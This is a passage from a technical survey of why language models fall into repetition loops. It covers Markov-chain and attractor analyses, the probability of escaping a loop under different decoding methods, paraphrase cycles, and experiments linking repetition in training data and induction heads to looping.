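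Self-reinforcement and repeated-token divergence are compatible. Most of the evidence for reinforcement comes from repeated sentences or short runs of one word, and several of the studies described earlier exclude one-token cycles from their definition of a loop. In a run of one word, reinforcement can level off within about 20 copies, while the prompt keeps losing attention weight for hundreds or thousands more. Both effects result from how softmax divides attention. Extra copies increase the share that an induction head gives to the token to repeat and reduce the share that the early layers give to the text before the run.

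A false sink could also weaken copying directly, because an induction head reads the word from an earlier copy. Once the copies become sinks, their vectors are nearly the same as any other sink's, and their values are probably small, like the first token's. The head could then attend to a thousand copies of "crater" and get almost no information about the word. This step is a guess, but researchers could test it by measuring how much the induction heads add to the word's logit just before and after the copies become sinks.

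A model that diverges can start looping again. In one output that Yona and colleagues published, LLaMA-1 stopped repeating a single word and began a passage about the United States in the 19th century. Within a few sentences, it was repeating that the country was going through a time of great social change.

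## Repetition loops as Markov chains, fixed points and cycles

Researchers often use the word "attractor" for a pattern that a model keeps falling into, like the sentence LLaMA-1 got stuck on. The word comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of processes that apply the same rule repeatedly, where it has an exact meaning that researchers can test.

The state of such a process is all the information that determines its next step. If F is the rule that turns one state into the next, a state s is a fixed point when F(s) = s. A limit cycle is a series of states that the process repeats in order, such as s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₁. A fixed point or cycle is an attractor if the process also ends up there from nearby states. The states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is at an attracting fixed point, because it rolls back after a push. A marble balanced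 on top of an upturned bowl is also at a fixed point, but any push sends it away. Similarly, a loop can repeat forever without being an attractor.

### What counts as the state

The simplest state for a text generator is the last token. Even in the South Crater loop under greedy decoding, this isn't enough to determine the next token, because "the" has two different successors. The last two tokens are enough to distinguish the two occurrences of "the", which makes the loop a cycle of 14 states. But a transformer reads far more than two tokens, and its next prediction can depend on any of them.

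A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats everything in the context window, the text that the model can read at once, as the state. Any language model with a limited window then fits the definition exactly.

The drawback of treating the contents of the context window as the state is that states almost never repeat. While the window is filling up, every new token makes the state longer, so no state can recur. Once the window is full, the model drops its oldest token for each new one, and a 14-token loop can become a true cycle. Filling a window of 8,192 tokens takes about 585 copies of the South Crater sentence. Most loops in experiments hit a length limit long before that, so they are cycles in the text but not yet in the state.

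A greedy generator that never ends its text must eventually enter a true cycle, because the number of possible context windows is finite. This explains very little about real loops, because a large model could in principle generate new text for longer than anyone could observe. Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions for GPT-3 at about 10^9632.

### A Markov chain of single words

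In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) used the cruder state so that they could solve the mathematics. In their model, each word depends only on the one before it. For a vocabulary of n words, the matrix B holds the probability Bᵢⱼ that word j follows word i. Each word also has some probability of leading to an end-of-text marker, which is an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves.

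They call any stretch of text that starts and ends with the same word a loop, and they count a repetition when the same loop occurs twice in a row. Let ζ be the share of entries in B that are above zero, so that a word has ζn possible successors on average. Their measure of repetition follows in four steps:

1. About (ζn)ᵏ paths of k steps start from a given word, and about (ζn)ᵏ/n of them lead back to it.
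2. The total probability of being back at word i after k steps is (Bᵏ)ᵢᵢ. Shared equally among the returning paths, this gives each one n(Bᵏ)ᵢᵢ/(ζn)ᵏ.
3. The probability of taking the same path twice is the square of that. Multiplied by the number of returning paths, it comes to n((Bᵏ)ᵢᵢ)²/(ζn)ᵏ.
4. Fu and colleagues replace ((Bᵏ)ᵢᵢ)² with (B²ᵏ)ᵢᵢ, which is at least as large and easier to handle. They then average over all words and add up the results for every k.

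The result is the average repetition probability:

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

If the three words of a vocabulary form a cycle, and each leads to the next with probability 0.9 and ends the text with probability 0.1, R is 3.40. If each word instead leads to each of the three words, including itself, with probability 0.3, the chance of ending is the same but R is only 0.37. R can exceed 1, as in the first case, so it is an index of repetition, not a probability. Step 4 also counts every return after 2k steps, including those by a different route.

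Greedy decoding gives every word exactly one successor, so ζn is 1. In the three-word example with no chance of ending, R is infinite because once a word recurs, the same words must follow it again.

### Why high-inflow words favour loops

The inflow of word j is the sum of the probabilities of moving to it from every word, including itself, Σᵢ Bᵢⱼ. Each row of B sums to at most one, so the average inflow is also at most one. If twenty words each led to "the" with probability 0.4, those words alone would give it an inflow of 8, and a text that left "the" would have many ways back to it.

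A word's inflow is related to its frequency, but inflow counts every preceding word equally, whereas frequency depends on how common the preceding words are. A word that reliably follows a thousand rare words has a high inflow but may still be rare.

Fu and colleagues connect inflow to repetition through an upper limit on R. Written slightly more compactly than in their paper, it is

R ≤ ‖B²‖ / minᵢ [ζn − ½(outᵢ + inᵢ)]

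Here ‖B²‖ measures the overall size of B². The sums of row i and column i of B², written outᵢ and inᵢ, give the flow out of and into word i over two steps. The limit holds only if the diagonal of the matrix ζnI − B² is large compared with its other entries. Because the formula takes the minimum over all words, one word with a very high inflow can shrink the denominator and raise the limit for the whole model.

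A higher limit allows more repetition but doesn't prove that more occurs. To test the idea, the team merged predictable word pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens and trained a transformer on the result. With a strong version of this change, 15.6% of the short sequences in the model's text were duplicates, against about 19% for ordinary top-k and top-p sampling. But the team chose pairs by how likely the second word was to follow the first, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of high inflow from that of predictability. In their published example, the altered model still wrote four times that a battalion had been involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom, changing little except the month. Vera Zúñiga (2026) tested the inflow idea on ready-made models in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, and the results did not support it once word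 frequency was controlled for.

The theory better explains how decoding methods affect repetition. It predicts that a higher temperature reduces repetition by spreading out the probabilities, and that cutting off unlikely words at a fixed temperature, as top-k and top-p sampling do, increases it. The second prediction fits the locked loops that Chen and Wang later found under top-p sampling.

### What a first-order chain leaves out

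A first-order Markov chain over words can loop, but it can't show self-reinforcement, because its state doesn't include the number of earlier copies. If the chain gives "oranges" a probability of 0.2 after "love", that probability stays at 0.2 whether the context contains one earlier copy of "I love oranges" or a hundred. In the repeated-sentence experiment, all its curves would be flat.

A longer memory does not fully solve the problem. If the state were the last 28 tokens, the chain could distinguish one copy of the South Crater sentence from two, but not two from fifty. Fu and colleagues' chain, decoded greedily, also could not produce the greedy text they print from their own transformer. That text has "the 1st Battalion", then "the 2nd Battalion", then repeats the 1st, but in a greedy chain "the" can have only one successor.

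They do extend the theory to general models, by letting the matrix at each step differ from B by a small random amount. They prove that R then probably stays close to its original value:

Pr(|R − R′| ≥ a) ≤ 3ζnδ² / (a²(ζn − 4)(ζn − 1))

where R′ is the value for the general model and δ² is the variance of the changes. The proof needs these changes to be independent and to average zero. In a loop, self-reinforcement changes the probabilities in the same direction at every copy, so the assumption fails in exactly the case of interest. The result also requires ζn to be above 4, which excludes greedy decoding.

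One way to keep the Markov framework is to include the count in the state. The Pólya urn, a classic model of self-reinforcement, does this. It starts with one red ball and one blue, and each step draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After one red draw the chance of red is 2/3, and after nine in a row it is 10/11. These odds depend on the contents of the urn, not just on the last colour drawn.

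### The arithmetic of escape

If a loop's token probabilities have stopped changing, the chance of another full cycle under pure sampling is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in that cycle. The table illustrates this with a hypothetical 10-token sentence in which every token has the same probability.

| Probability of each token | One more cycle | Ten more cycles | 100 more cycles | Average number of further cycles |
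|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 9.5 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 99 |

Raising each token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the loop last about ten times as long. But if just one token in a ten-token cycle has a probability of 0.5 and the other nine have 0.999, the chance of another cycle is only about 50%. The first word of the sentence is probably the hardest to repeat, so the loop is most likely to break there.

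The calculation counts any different token as an escape, so it can overestimate how easily a model leaves a loop. A model that replaces one word may still repeat the rest of the sentence, or may soon start another loop, as happened repeatedly in the LoopGuard experiments.

### When escape is certain in the long run

Let c be the chance of leaving the loop during one cycle. If c never drops below some ε > 0, the chance of remaining in the loop for m cycles is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which approaches zero as m grows. Escape is then certain eventually, although it may take very many cycles.

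Self-reinforcement complicates this because it can lower c, the chance of leaving the loop, with every copy. The chance that the loop never ends is then the infinite product (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)…. If no cₘ equals 1, this product is zero exactly when the sum of the cₘ is infinite. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, use this fact to determine when a model is certain to end its text.

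If the chance of leaving the loop, cₘ, falls slowly enough, the loop is still certain to end. When cₘ is 1/(m + 1), the chance of still being in the loop after m cycles is 1/(m + 1), or 1% after 99. The chance of drawing only red balls from the Pólya urn in m draws is the same, so a loop can reinforce itself and still be certain to end. If cₘ is 1/(m + 1)², half of all loops last forever. Du and colleagues give a similar example, a small recurrent network whose chance of ending the text is always positive but falls so quickly that about 30% of texts never end.

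They also prove that this can't happen to a transformer with a fixed number of layers. However long the text becomes, the model's internal vectors are bounded, so its logits are too. Softmax then gives every token, including the end-of-text token, a probability above some positive floor. Under pure sampling, a transformer must therefore eventually leave any loop. The proof gives no useful value for the floor, and if it were one in a trillion, leaving the loop could take around a trillion tokens.

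The guarantee no longer holds when the decoding method removes the alternatives. Greedy decoding does this at every step, and top-p sampling does it throughout a fully locked loop.

Zekri and colleagues reach a compatible result for a model that keeps writing indefinitely. Their chain has a single stationary distribution, meaning that the long-run share of time it spends in each state doesn't depend on the prompt. Under sampling, the model can therefore stay in a loop for a while, but not permanently. They illustrate this with a tiny GPT-like model that writes only 0s and 1s and sees three digits at a time. It needed about 300 steps to reach the stationary distribution at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2. At temperature 0.2, it had not reached it after a million steps.

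### Measuring a collapse in the model's predictions

Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, look for repetition in the model's predictions instead of its words. At every position t they record the vector xₜ, which contains the log-probability of each possible next token. They then calculate S(ε), the share of pairs of positions whose vectors are less than a distance ε apart. The correlation dimension d describes how this share shrinks with the distance:

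S(ε) ∝ εᵈ as ε → 0

For points spread evenly along a line, halving ε halves the number of close pairs, so d is 1. On a flat surface, the number falls to a quarter, so d is 2. If a 14-token loop produced exactly the same 14 vectors in every cycle, about one pair in 14 would be at distance zero, so the number of close pairs would stop falling as ε shrank, and d would be 0.

Encyclopedia articles had a dimension of about 6.5 in well-trained models, and shuffled text was above 10. Text with explicit repetition averaged 1.83, close to the Pólya urn's values, which were below 2. Its dimension may have stayed above zero because the model's predictions kept changing slightly from copy to copy. When models could see only one preceding token, which makes them first-order Markov chains, ordinary articles had a dimension of only about 3.

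The measure is less sensitive to surface wording than counts of repeated sequences are. Rewriting ten Japanese novels in a purely phonetic script raised rep-2 from 0.60 to 0.78 but raised the dimension only from 6.44 to 6.57. However, incoherent text can also have a low dimension. In a test using answers that GPT-4o had deliberately made bad, repetitive answers averaged 3.80 and incoherent ones 3.96, compared with 5.04 for normal answers.

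Du and Tanaka-Ishii describe degeneration as a sudden and generally irreversible collapse onto a lower-dimensional attractor. The attractor is their interpretation of a measured drop in dimension. They did not disturb a repetitive text to see whether the model returned to the repetition, and most of their repetitive examples were not spontaneous loops. A transformer can also leave any loop under sampling, so the collapse can be strictly irreversible only under decoding methods that prevent this.

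### Two-step cycles in paraphrasing

A cycle is much easier to verify when the state is a single sentence. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. Each round was a separate request containing only the latest version. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins".

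With greedy decoding, one exact repeat almost certainly means a cycle. The next version depends only on the current sentence, so when a sentence returns, the same sentences must follow it again, apart from small variations in the hardware. Across four models and 450 starting sentences, greedy decoding typically led to a fixed point or short cycle after a few rounds. Sampling produced many more distinct sentences, and a single repeat under sampling is only weak evidence of a cycle. In tests on whole paragraphs using GPT-4o-mini with sampling, paragraphs rarely repeated exactly, although individual sentences often did.

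Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had already found two-step cycles over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, using a looser test. They measured how similar each version was to the one two rounds earlier:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where Tᵢ is the text after round i and d is the share of the text that would need editing to turn one version into the other. Scores for English sentences included 0.60 for Llama-3-70B and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A model that returned its input unchanged would score 1, so τ alone can't identify a two-step cycle. Comparisons between all the rounds are more convincing, because odd-numbered versions resembled each other and even-numbered versions did too.

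The cycles persisted when Wang and colleagues switched at random among four prompts or alternated among four models. Prompting for more varied grammar lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.67. To test whether the texts would return to the cycle after a disturbance, they edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms reduced τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words reduced it to 0.62. Some of that drop may come directly from the edits, so the tendency to return could be stronger than the scores indicate. This is reasonable evidence of attraction to a group of similar sentences, though not to an exact pair.

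This pattern seems to arise partly because paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, A is usually a good paraphrase of B. Repeated translation into another language and back showed the same pattern, with a τ of 0.87. When the prompt also included the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement, but the effect that Xu and colleagues measured requires earlier copies in the context. Each request in Wang and colleagues' experiment contained only one version of the text, so copies could not accumulate. These cycles are mathematically similar to ordinary repetition loops but probably have different causes.

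### Pushing a settled loop

Ordinary text generation adds each new piece to what came before, whereas paraphrasing replaces the old text. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) compared these two update rules and a dialogue format in 30-step loops, mainly using GPT-4o-mini. At a chosen step, the experiment inserted between 5 and 400 tokens of text, and up to 3,000 in some tests. Kaplanski then clustered the texts by meaning and checked whether a disturbed run ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run with the same prompt.

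In the loops that kept adding text, two undisturbed runs ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling. About 40 tokens of well-fitted material were enough for half of the runs to end in a different cluster, but this overstates the loops' fragility because it includes that baseline. The largest effect above the baseline was 32 percentage points, at 400 tokens.

Whether an insertion had a lasting effect depended on how much earlier text the loop kept. When it kept only the latest 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs had left their original cluster and stayed out after a 400-token insertion, and about 16% were still in the cluster that the insertion had pushed them into. The inserted text had usually been dropped before these runs ended. With the full history, the share that left for good passed 50% at around 400 inserted tokens and levelled off at 75% to 80%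 by 1,500. At high doses, 74% to 79% of runs left for good when different passages were combined, compared with 54% to 58% when the same passage was repeated.

The apparent ease of disrupting loops that replaced their text was largely an artefact, because the inserted text became the entire next state. When the model could see the insertion for one step without it replacing the state, only 12% to 32% of runs switched.

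This tests attraction more directly than a low correlation dimension does, because it measures whether a disturbed run returns. It still tests clusters of meaning, and Kaplanski states that the results do not prove that attractors in the classical sense exist. The loops also weren't selected for exact repetition, so the 40-token figure is weak evidence about how to stop the South Crater sentence from repeating.

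### When an attractor belongs to the test

Even a carefully measured attractor can depend on how the researcher runs the model. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) arranged tokens in a ring and repeatedly replaced each one with a model's prediction from its closest neighbours. As the sampling temperature fell, Pythia-410M filled most of the ring with line breaks. The change was sharp enough to look like a phase transition at a temperature of about 0.44.

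The line breaks in Pythia's ring came from a fixed point. When the state was just two tokens and Pythia always chose the most likely next one, 18 of 24 random starts ended in an endless series of line breaks. This fits the definition of an attractor, since the state maps to itself and other states lead to it. GPT-2 Medium had no such point and ended in 11 different places. Putting one beginning-of-text token in front reduced the share of line breaks in Pythia's ring from 74% to 24%, and widening the view from two neighbours on each side to three removed most of the effect, so the attractor depended on both the model and a very narrow view of the text.

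Vera Zúñiga's remedy is to vary the test and the model one at a time, which shows whether a result depends on the test or on the model.

The number of copies matters in the same way. In *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026), Vera Zúñiga gave Pythia-410M two copies of each of 3,471 tokens, and a third copy was the most likely continuation for only 8 of them. But in other small models, another copy becomes steadily more likely as a short run of a single word gets longer, so a token that is not a fixed point after two copies might become one after twenty.

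There is good evidence that ordinary loops recur, but much less that they attract the model back after a disturbance. The closest test so far is by Mahaut and Franzon, who used top-p sampling and found that copied loops kept their wording better than natural ones. A fuller test would replace a few tokens after 2, 5, 10 and 50 copies, continue with greedy decoding and record how often the original sentence came back. If self-reinforcement deepens the basin of attraction, then as copies accumulate the model should return to the sentence more often and after larger changes.

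## Repetition in training data as a cause

A transformer starts training with random weights, so it must learn its induction heads and its self-reinforcement during training. Li and colleagues argue that it learns to loop from its training text. People repeat words, the model learns to predict those repetitions, and this tendency develops into loops when the model generates text. If they are right, a model trained on less repetitive text should loop less, and a model that learned nothing from repetition should hardly loop at all.

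Repetition here means words that recur within one document, as "crater" does in an article about a crater. Repeating a whole document many times in the training set has almost the opposite effect on copying. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) confuses the two when it credits "repetition in, repetition out" to Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, who studied duplicated text in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022).

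### Sorting text by repetition

Li and colleagues took equal amounts of text from five sources: Wikitext-103, web pages, court opinions, and scientific papers from PubMed and ArXiv. They sorted the passages from each source by rep-2, the share of duplicated two-token sequences, and cut each sorted list into six parts with the same number of words. They trained 30 small GPT-2 models from scratch, one on each part, and had each model continue test passages from its own source with greedy decoding.

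Within every source, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and the correlation was strong. It was weaker across sources. Two models could differ considerably in how much they repeated even when their training texts had the same rep-2, so rep-2 doesn't capture everything in the data that affects repetition.

Sorting by rep-2 also sorts by any property correlated with it. Long passages tend to score higher than short ones, and lists and legal boilerplate also tend to score high. The experiment therefore can't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the kinds of text where it is common.

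The models also repeated themselves more than ten times as much as their training text did. On Wikitext-103, human text has a rep-2 of 3.56%, while a model trained on the whole collection reached 47.05%. A model that simply reproduced the statistics of its training text would score about 4%, so something in the model or the decoding method must amplify the repetition in the data. Self-reinforcement under greedy decoding is the obvious candidate.

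### Hiding repeated words during training

To test for causation, Li and colleagues trained models on complete datasets but often prevented them from looking back at repeated words. They call this repetition dropout. It adds a term to the attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + mⱼ)

where mⱼ is −∞ if the program hides token j and 0 if it doesn't. A hidden token gets no attention.

In the text "the crater is old and the crater is deep", the pairs "the crater" and "crater is" both occur twice. The program hides each repeated pair with a probability of 0.6, and when it hides a pair, it hides every occurrence, including the first. "Crater" belongs to both pairs, so it is hidden with a probability of 1 − 0.4², or 84%. Each layer makes its own draws, and the hiding stops once training ends. The repeated words stay in the text and the model still has to predict them, but the earlier copy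 may be hidden.

The table shows rep-2, in percent, for 128-token continuations under greedy decoding. In the second row, the program hid the same number of tokens, chosen at random.

| Training | Wikitext-103 | Court opinions | Web pages | Wikitext perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05 | 51.74 | 73.96 | 21.98 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33 | 38.82 | 63.43 | 23.50 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 9.78 | 10.15 | 25.24 | 28.26 |
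| Human text | 3.56 | 2.77 | 4.53 | – |

Hiding repeated tokens removed most of the repetition, far more than hiding random tokens did. Hiding repeated tokens also reduced repetition in a model that had already learned to repeat itself. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on Wikitext-103 for three passes, rep-2 was 54.26% with ordinary training and 11.36% with repetition dropout.

The method raised perplexity on Wikitext by 29%, so the model became clearly worse at predicting real text, where an earlier mention of a word is often a good clue to what comes next. The outputs also suggest that the method replaced repetition with hallucination, as Ivgi and colleagues would predict for a model that has nothing true to add. Given a passage about Chinese literary criticism, the ordinary GPT2-XL repeatedly wrote that early modernist poets "were influenced by the writings of the early modernist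 poets". The altered model moved on to new claims, including a 1904 translation by "the American scholar and translator John W. D. Rockefeller", who appears to be invented.

Repetition dropout leaves the training text unchanged, but it tends to hide the tokens that an induction head needs to attend to, which deprives the model of chances to practise copying. The experiment is therefore good evidence that loops depend on learning to copy repeated words. It is weaker evidence that the same model would have stopped looping if people had written less repetitively.

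Şahin and colleagues reduced copying by excluding tokens that completed an already seen pair from the training loss. A stricter version, which treated near-identical tokens such as "National" with and without a leading space as the same, excluded 52.5% of all tokens. It cut the accuracy of copying random sequences by 89%, compared with 66% for the original version.

If the training objective skips every token that completes a pair of tokens seen earlier in the text, the model is trained on what follows a repeated token only when copying the earlier continuation would be wrong. Training can therefore teach the model not to copy, and on ordinary prose it did get worse at continuing repeated passages as training went on. Both experiments thus do more than remove repetition from the data.

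### Which repetitions teach copying

In Wikitext-103, a sentence almost never directly follows its own copy, so it isn't obvious where a model would learn to loop on sentences. Li and colleagues looked for the source in ordinary repetition, sampling 300 cases of a word pair repeated within a 256-word passage and sorting them by purpose. Almost half were grammatical, with words such as articles and conjunctions. About a quarter were terms from the text's subject, like "H. gammarus" in an article on the lobster *Homarus gammarus*. The rest were stock phrases like "pair of", for which English has few alternatives.

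They then hid the earlier occurrence from a trained GPT-2 and measured how the probability of the later one changed. It dropped noticeably for subject words but stayed about the same for grammatical words and stock phrases, presumably because the model has learned those from the language in general and can predict them without the earlier occurrence.

If so, only about a quarter of the repetitions in the sample encourage copying. These repetitions are also hard to do without, since consistency matters most to readers in names and technical terms. The model must still generalize on its own from repeating a lobster's name to repeating a whole sentence, as Yan and colleagues also had to assume.

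### Fine-tuning and model size

Larger models loop less, but increasing size alone is an inefficient way to reduce repetition. Li and colleagues found that rep-2 fell sharply as Meta's OPT models grew to 6.7 billion parameters, then levelled off. The 66-billion-parameter model still produced very repetitive text.

Chat models loop less than the base models they come from, possibly because their fine-tuning examples contain little repetition. To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately on Alpaca (a set of instructions with answers), on 50,000 Wikitext sentences in the same format, and on both together. All scores are percentages.

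| Fine-tuning text | Rep-2 of that text | Rep-2 of output | Rep-4 of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79 | 38.52 |
| Alpaca | 5.54 | 15.08 | 8.93 |
| Alpaca and Wikitext | 9.67 | 41.63 | 32.29 |
| Wikitext | 10.31 | 54.10 | 36.80 |

Alpaca greatly reduced repetition, and mixing in Wikitext reversed most of that reduction. But the two datasets differ in much more than repetition. Alpaca teaches a model to answer a request and finish, while the Wikitext set gives it more of the encyclopedia prose that base models already loop on. The more repetitive text also didn't clearly increase repetition. It raised rep-2 from 47.79% to 54.10% but lowered rep-4 slightly, from 38.52% to 36.80%. Splitting a single dataset into more and less repetitive halves, as in the GPT-2 experiment, would have been a fairer test.

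*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) accepts the link to instruction data but notes that severe looping came back with reasoning models.

### Human books and stories by GPT models

The tenfold amplification comes from small models under greedy decoding, and it doesn't hold for language models in general. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, compared 100 long stories from each of four OpenAI models with human texts of similar length from Project Gutenberg. The average length ran from about 35,000 characters for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 600,000 for GPT-5. For each block length m, the number of repeats is

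D_m = T_m − K_m

where T_m is the number of blocks of m consecutive characters in the text and K_m is the number of distinct ones. "Banana" has five two-letter blocks, of which three are distinct ("ba", "an", "na"), so D₂ is 2. Dividing D_m by T_m would give rep-n for characters instead of tokens.

Human books repeat longer strings than random text does. In the novel *The Hermit of Far End*, strings of nearly 60 characters recur, far longer than the repeats in a shuffled copy of the same text. In a text of n characters, the length of the longest repeat grows roughly as (log₂ n)^η, where η is about 1 for random text and slightly above 2 for the human books. Text from earlier GPT models had higher values of η, which reflects many long, uninformative repeats, but GPT-5's average was close to the human one.

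On a second measure, GPT-5 differs from people in the opposite direction. Tanaka-Ishii estimated how fast the number of possible blocks grows as the blocks get longer. This number should grow slowly in a text that keeps returning to its own phrases and names. It grew faster in text from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini than in the human books, which suggests that these models reuse what they have already written less than novelists do.

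The comparison shows that a model can learn from repetitive human text without amplifying the repetition. It can't show why, because these models differ from those in the GPT-2 experiments in size, later training and decoding, and OpenAI has not published their training data.

### Does data explain the rival accounts?

Li and colleagues also argue that three other explanations of looping, based on high-inflow words, the likelihood objective and self-reinforcement, reduce to repetition in the data, because the remedy that each inspired works by penalizing repeated words. They tested this for two of the remedies by narrowing the set of words each one targets. The table gives rep-2 on Wikitext-103.

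| Remedy | Share of training words targeted | Rep-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 47.05% |
| Merge all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.91% |
| Merge only repeated high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 43.62% |
| Merge random high-inflow pairs | 8.1% | 52.41% |
| Straight to Gradient, all earlier words | 100% | 12.49% |
| Straight to Gradient, only repeated words | 19.0% | 17.53% |
| Straight to Gradient, random earlier words | 19.0% | 22.97% |
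| DITTO | 25.0% | 44.24% |

There is good evidence that repetition in training data explains why merging high-inflow word pairs reduces repetition. Inflow is Fu and colleagues' measure of how strongly other words lead to a given word. Merging only the repeated pairs gave two thirds of the improvement with about a quarter of the words, and merging random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse. But the full remedy lowered rep-2 by only about five points, so there was little improvement to explain.

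The same test is much less convincing for the likelihood objective, which trains a model to give the actual next token a high probability. Straight to Gradient, which favours words that have not yet appeared, kept 85% of its effect when restricted to repeated words, but it also kept 70% when restricted to randomly chosen words. If penalizing repetition fully explained the effect, the random version should have done far worse.

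Li and colleagues make the better argument that repetition dropout uses the same likelihood objective and still produces little repetition, so the objective alone is not enough to make a model loop. The objective could still be necessary, since a different one might teach the model something else from the same repetitive text.

The argument about self-reinforcement rests on two observations. In human text, a subject word is usually more probable on its second appearance than on its first, so learning the effect improves the model's predictions. And the models trained with repetition dropout repeated some phrases but did not fall into endless loops. Running the repeated-sentence test from Xu and colleagues on a model trained with repetition dropout would settle the matter by showing whether its probabilities still climb with each copy. DITTO, the remedy that Xu and colleagues built on self-reinforcement,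 is little help because in this comparison it lowered rep-4 only from 32.64% to 28.34%, whereas they had reported a drop by half.

Self-reinforcement doesn't seem to reduce to repetition in the training data, though both accounts can be true. The training-data account describes how a model comes to expect repetition, while self-reinforcement is the effect of that expectation once the model's own output becomes part of its input.

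### What repeated data does to induction heads

If repetition within documents teaches copying, induction heads should form only when the training text has enough of it. Aoyama and colleagues measured how much is enough. They generated artificial text with word statistics from web pages and controlled two quantities:

- Frequency, P_A, is the share of tokens at which some token A returns after an earlier A B.
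- Reliability, P_B, is how often B then follows again.

If "South Crater" has occurred once, the next "South" adds to the frequency, and a "Crater" after it adds to the reliability.

They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities. Induction heads formed in some models and not in others, with a fairly clear boundary between them at

P_B = 0.156 × P_A^(−0.378)

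When 10% of tokens are such returns, the earlier continuation has to recur about 37% of the time, rising to about 89% when only 1% are. How reliably the continuation recurs matters more than how often returns occur, because a model gains little from copying if what followed last time poorly predicts what follows now.

Natural text gave a similar result. When Aoyama and colleagues selected web text so that only 30% of the passages contained a repeated word pair, no induction heads formed. Above that level, more repetition strengthened the heads but did not change when they appeared. Repetition alone was not enough. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head learned to match and attend in the usual way, even with both quantities at their highest setting.

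Duplicated documents have the opposite effect. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique and the rest repeated from a small pool of text. When a pool equal to 0.1% of the data was seen 100 times, making up 10% of the tokens, an 800-million-parameter model did about as well as a model less than half its size trained without the repeated text. At the same 10% share, a larger pool seen a few times did little harm, and so did a tiny pool seen thousands of times.

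They explain the peak in the middle as a tradeoff between memorizing and generalizing. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size about 2.2. Suppose the larger model does only as well as the smaller one on the unique 90% of its data, but memorizes the other 10% perfectly. Its average loss is then 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly below the original 2.0. Training therefore favors memorization if the pool of repeated data is small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity.

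Duplicated training data harmed copying more than general performance. Hernandez and colleagues measured copying by the loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated 11 times. With 3% duplicated data at the worst repeat count, some models copied as badly as ordinary models a third of their size, although their general loss was no worse than that of a model about 15% smaller. Duplication also weakened their induction heads. At the last three appearances of "Potters", a small model without feed-forward layers completed the name after "Pot" with a probability above 97% when trained on unique data, but below 4% when trained on duplicated data.

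Hernandez and colleagues trained two-layer models on data in which half the tokens came from duplicated text. When a paragraph was repeated in the input, most of these models predicted each further copy better than the last. But in the model trained with the most harmful number of repeats, additional copies didn't help at all, so self-reinforcement had vanished. Duplicated documents might therefore make exact loops rarer, though the study did not measure loops, and a damaged model can also repeat itself more because it is worse at producing anything else.

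Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, reran the loss measurements with each model's amount of training text matched to its size, and still found the peak. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst with a pool of about 4.5 million tokens seen some 155 times, and performed no better than a model trained on unique text with 67% of the computation. They found a similar peak in plain linear regression with duplicated samples, so the general damage need not involve attention. It is unknown whether copying still suffers more than the rest of the model's performance under these conditions.

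Developers routinely remove duplicate documents from training data, but neither line of evidence suggests that this would prevent loops. It leaves repetition within documents, and it may preserve the attention heads that sustain a loop. Removing repeated phrases within documents is more promising. It might harm in-context learning less than one would fear, because *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) found that pairs of phrases built on the same template matter more for in-context learning than repeated word sequences do.

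### Same data, different fixed points

Fully trained models differ widely in how often they repeat themselves. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found degenerate text in 1.9% of outputs from DeepSeek models and 10.3% of outputs from Qwen models when the models were given almost no prompt. But these families differ in data, design and training, so any of these could explain the gap.

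Vera Zúñiga looked for a cleaner comparison in September 2026 by counting fixed points in 17 publicly available models. The test starts from two random tokens. The model always adds the token it rates most probable, and it sees only the latest two:

xₜ₊₁ = argmax p(x | xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

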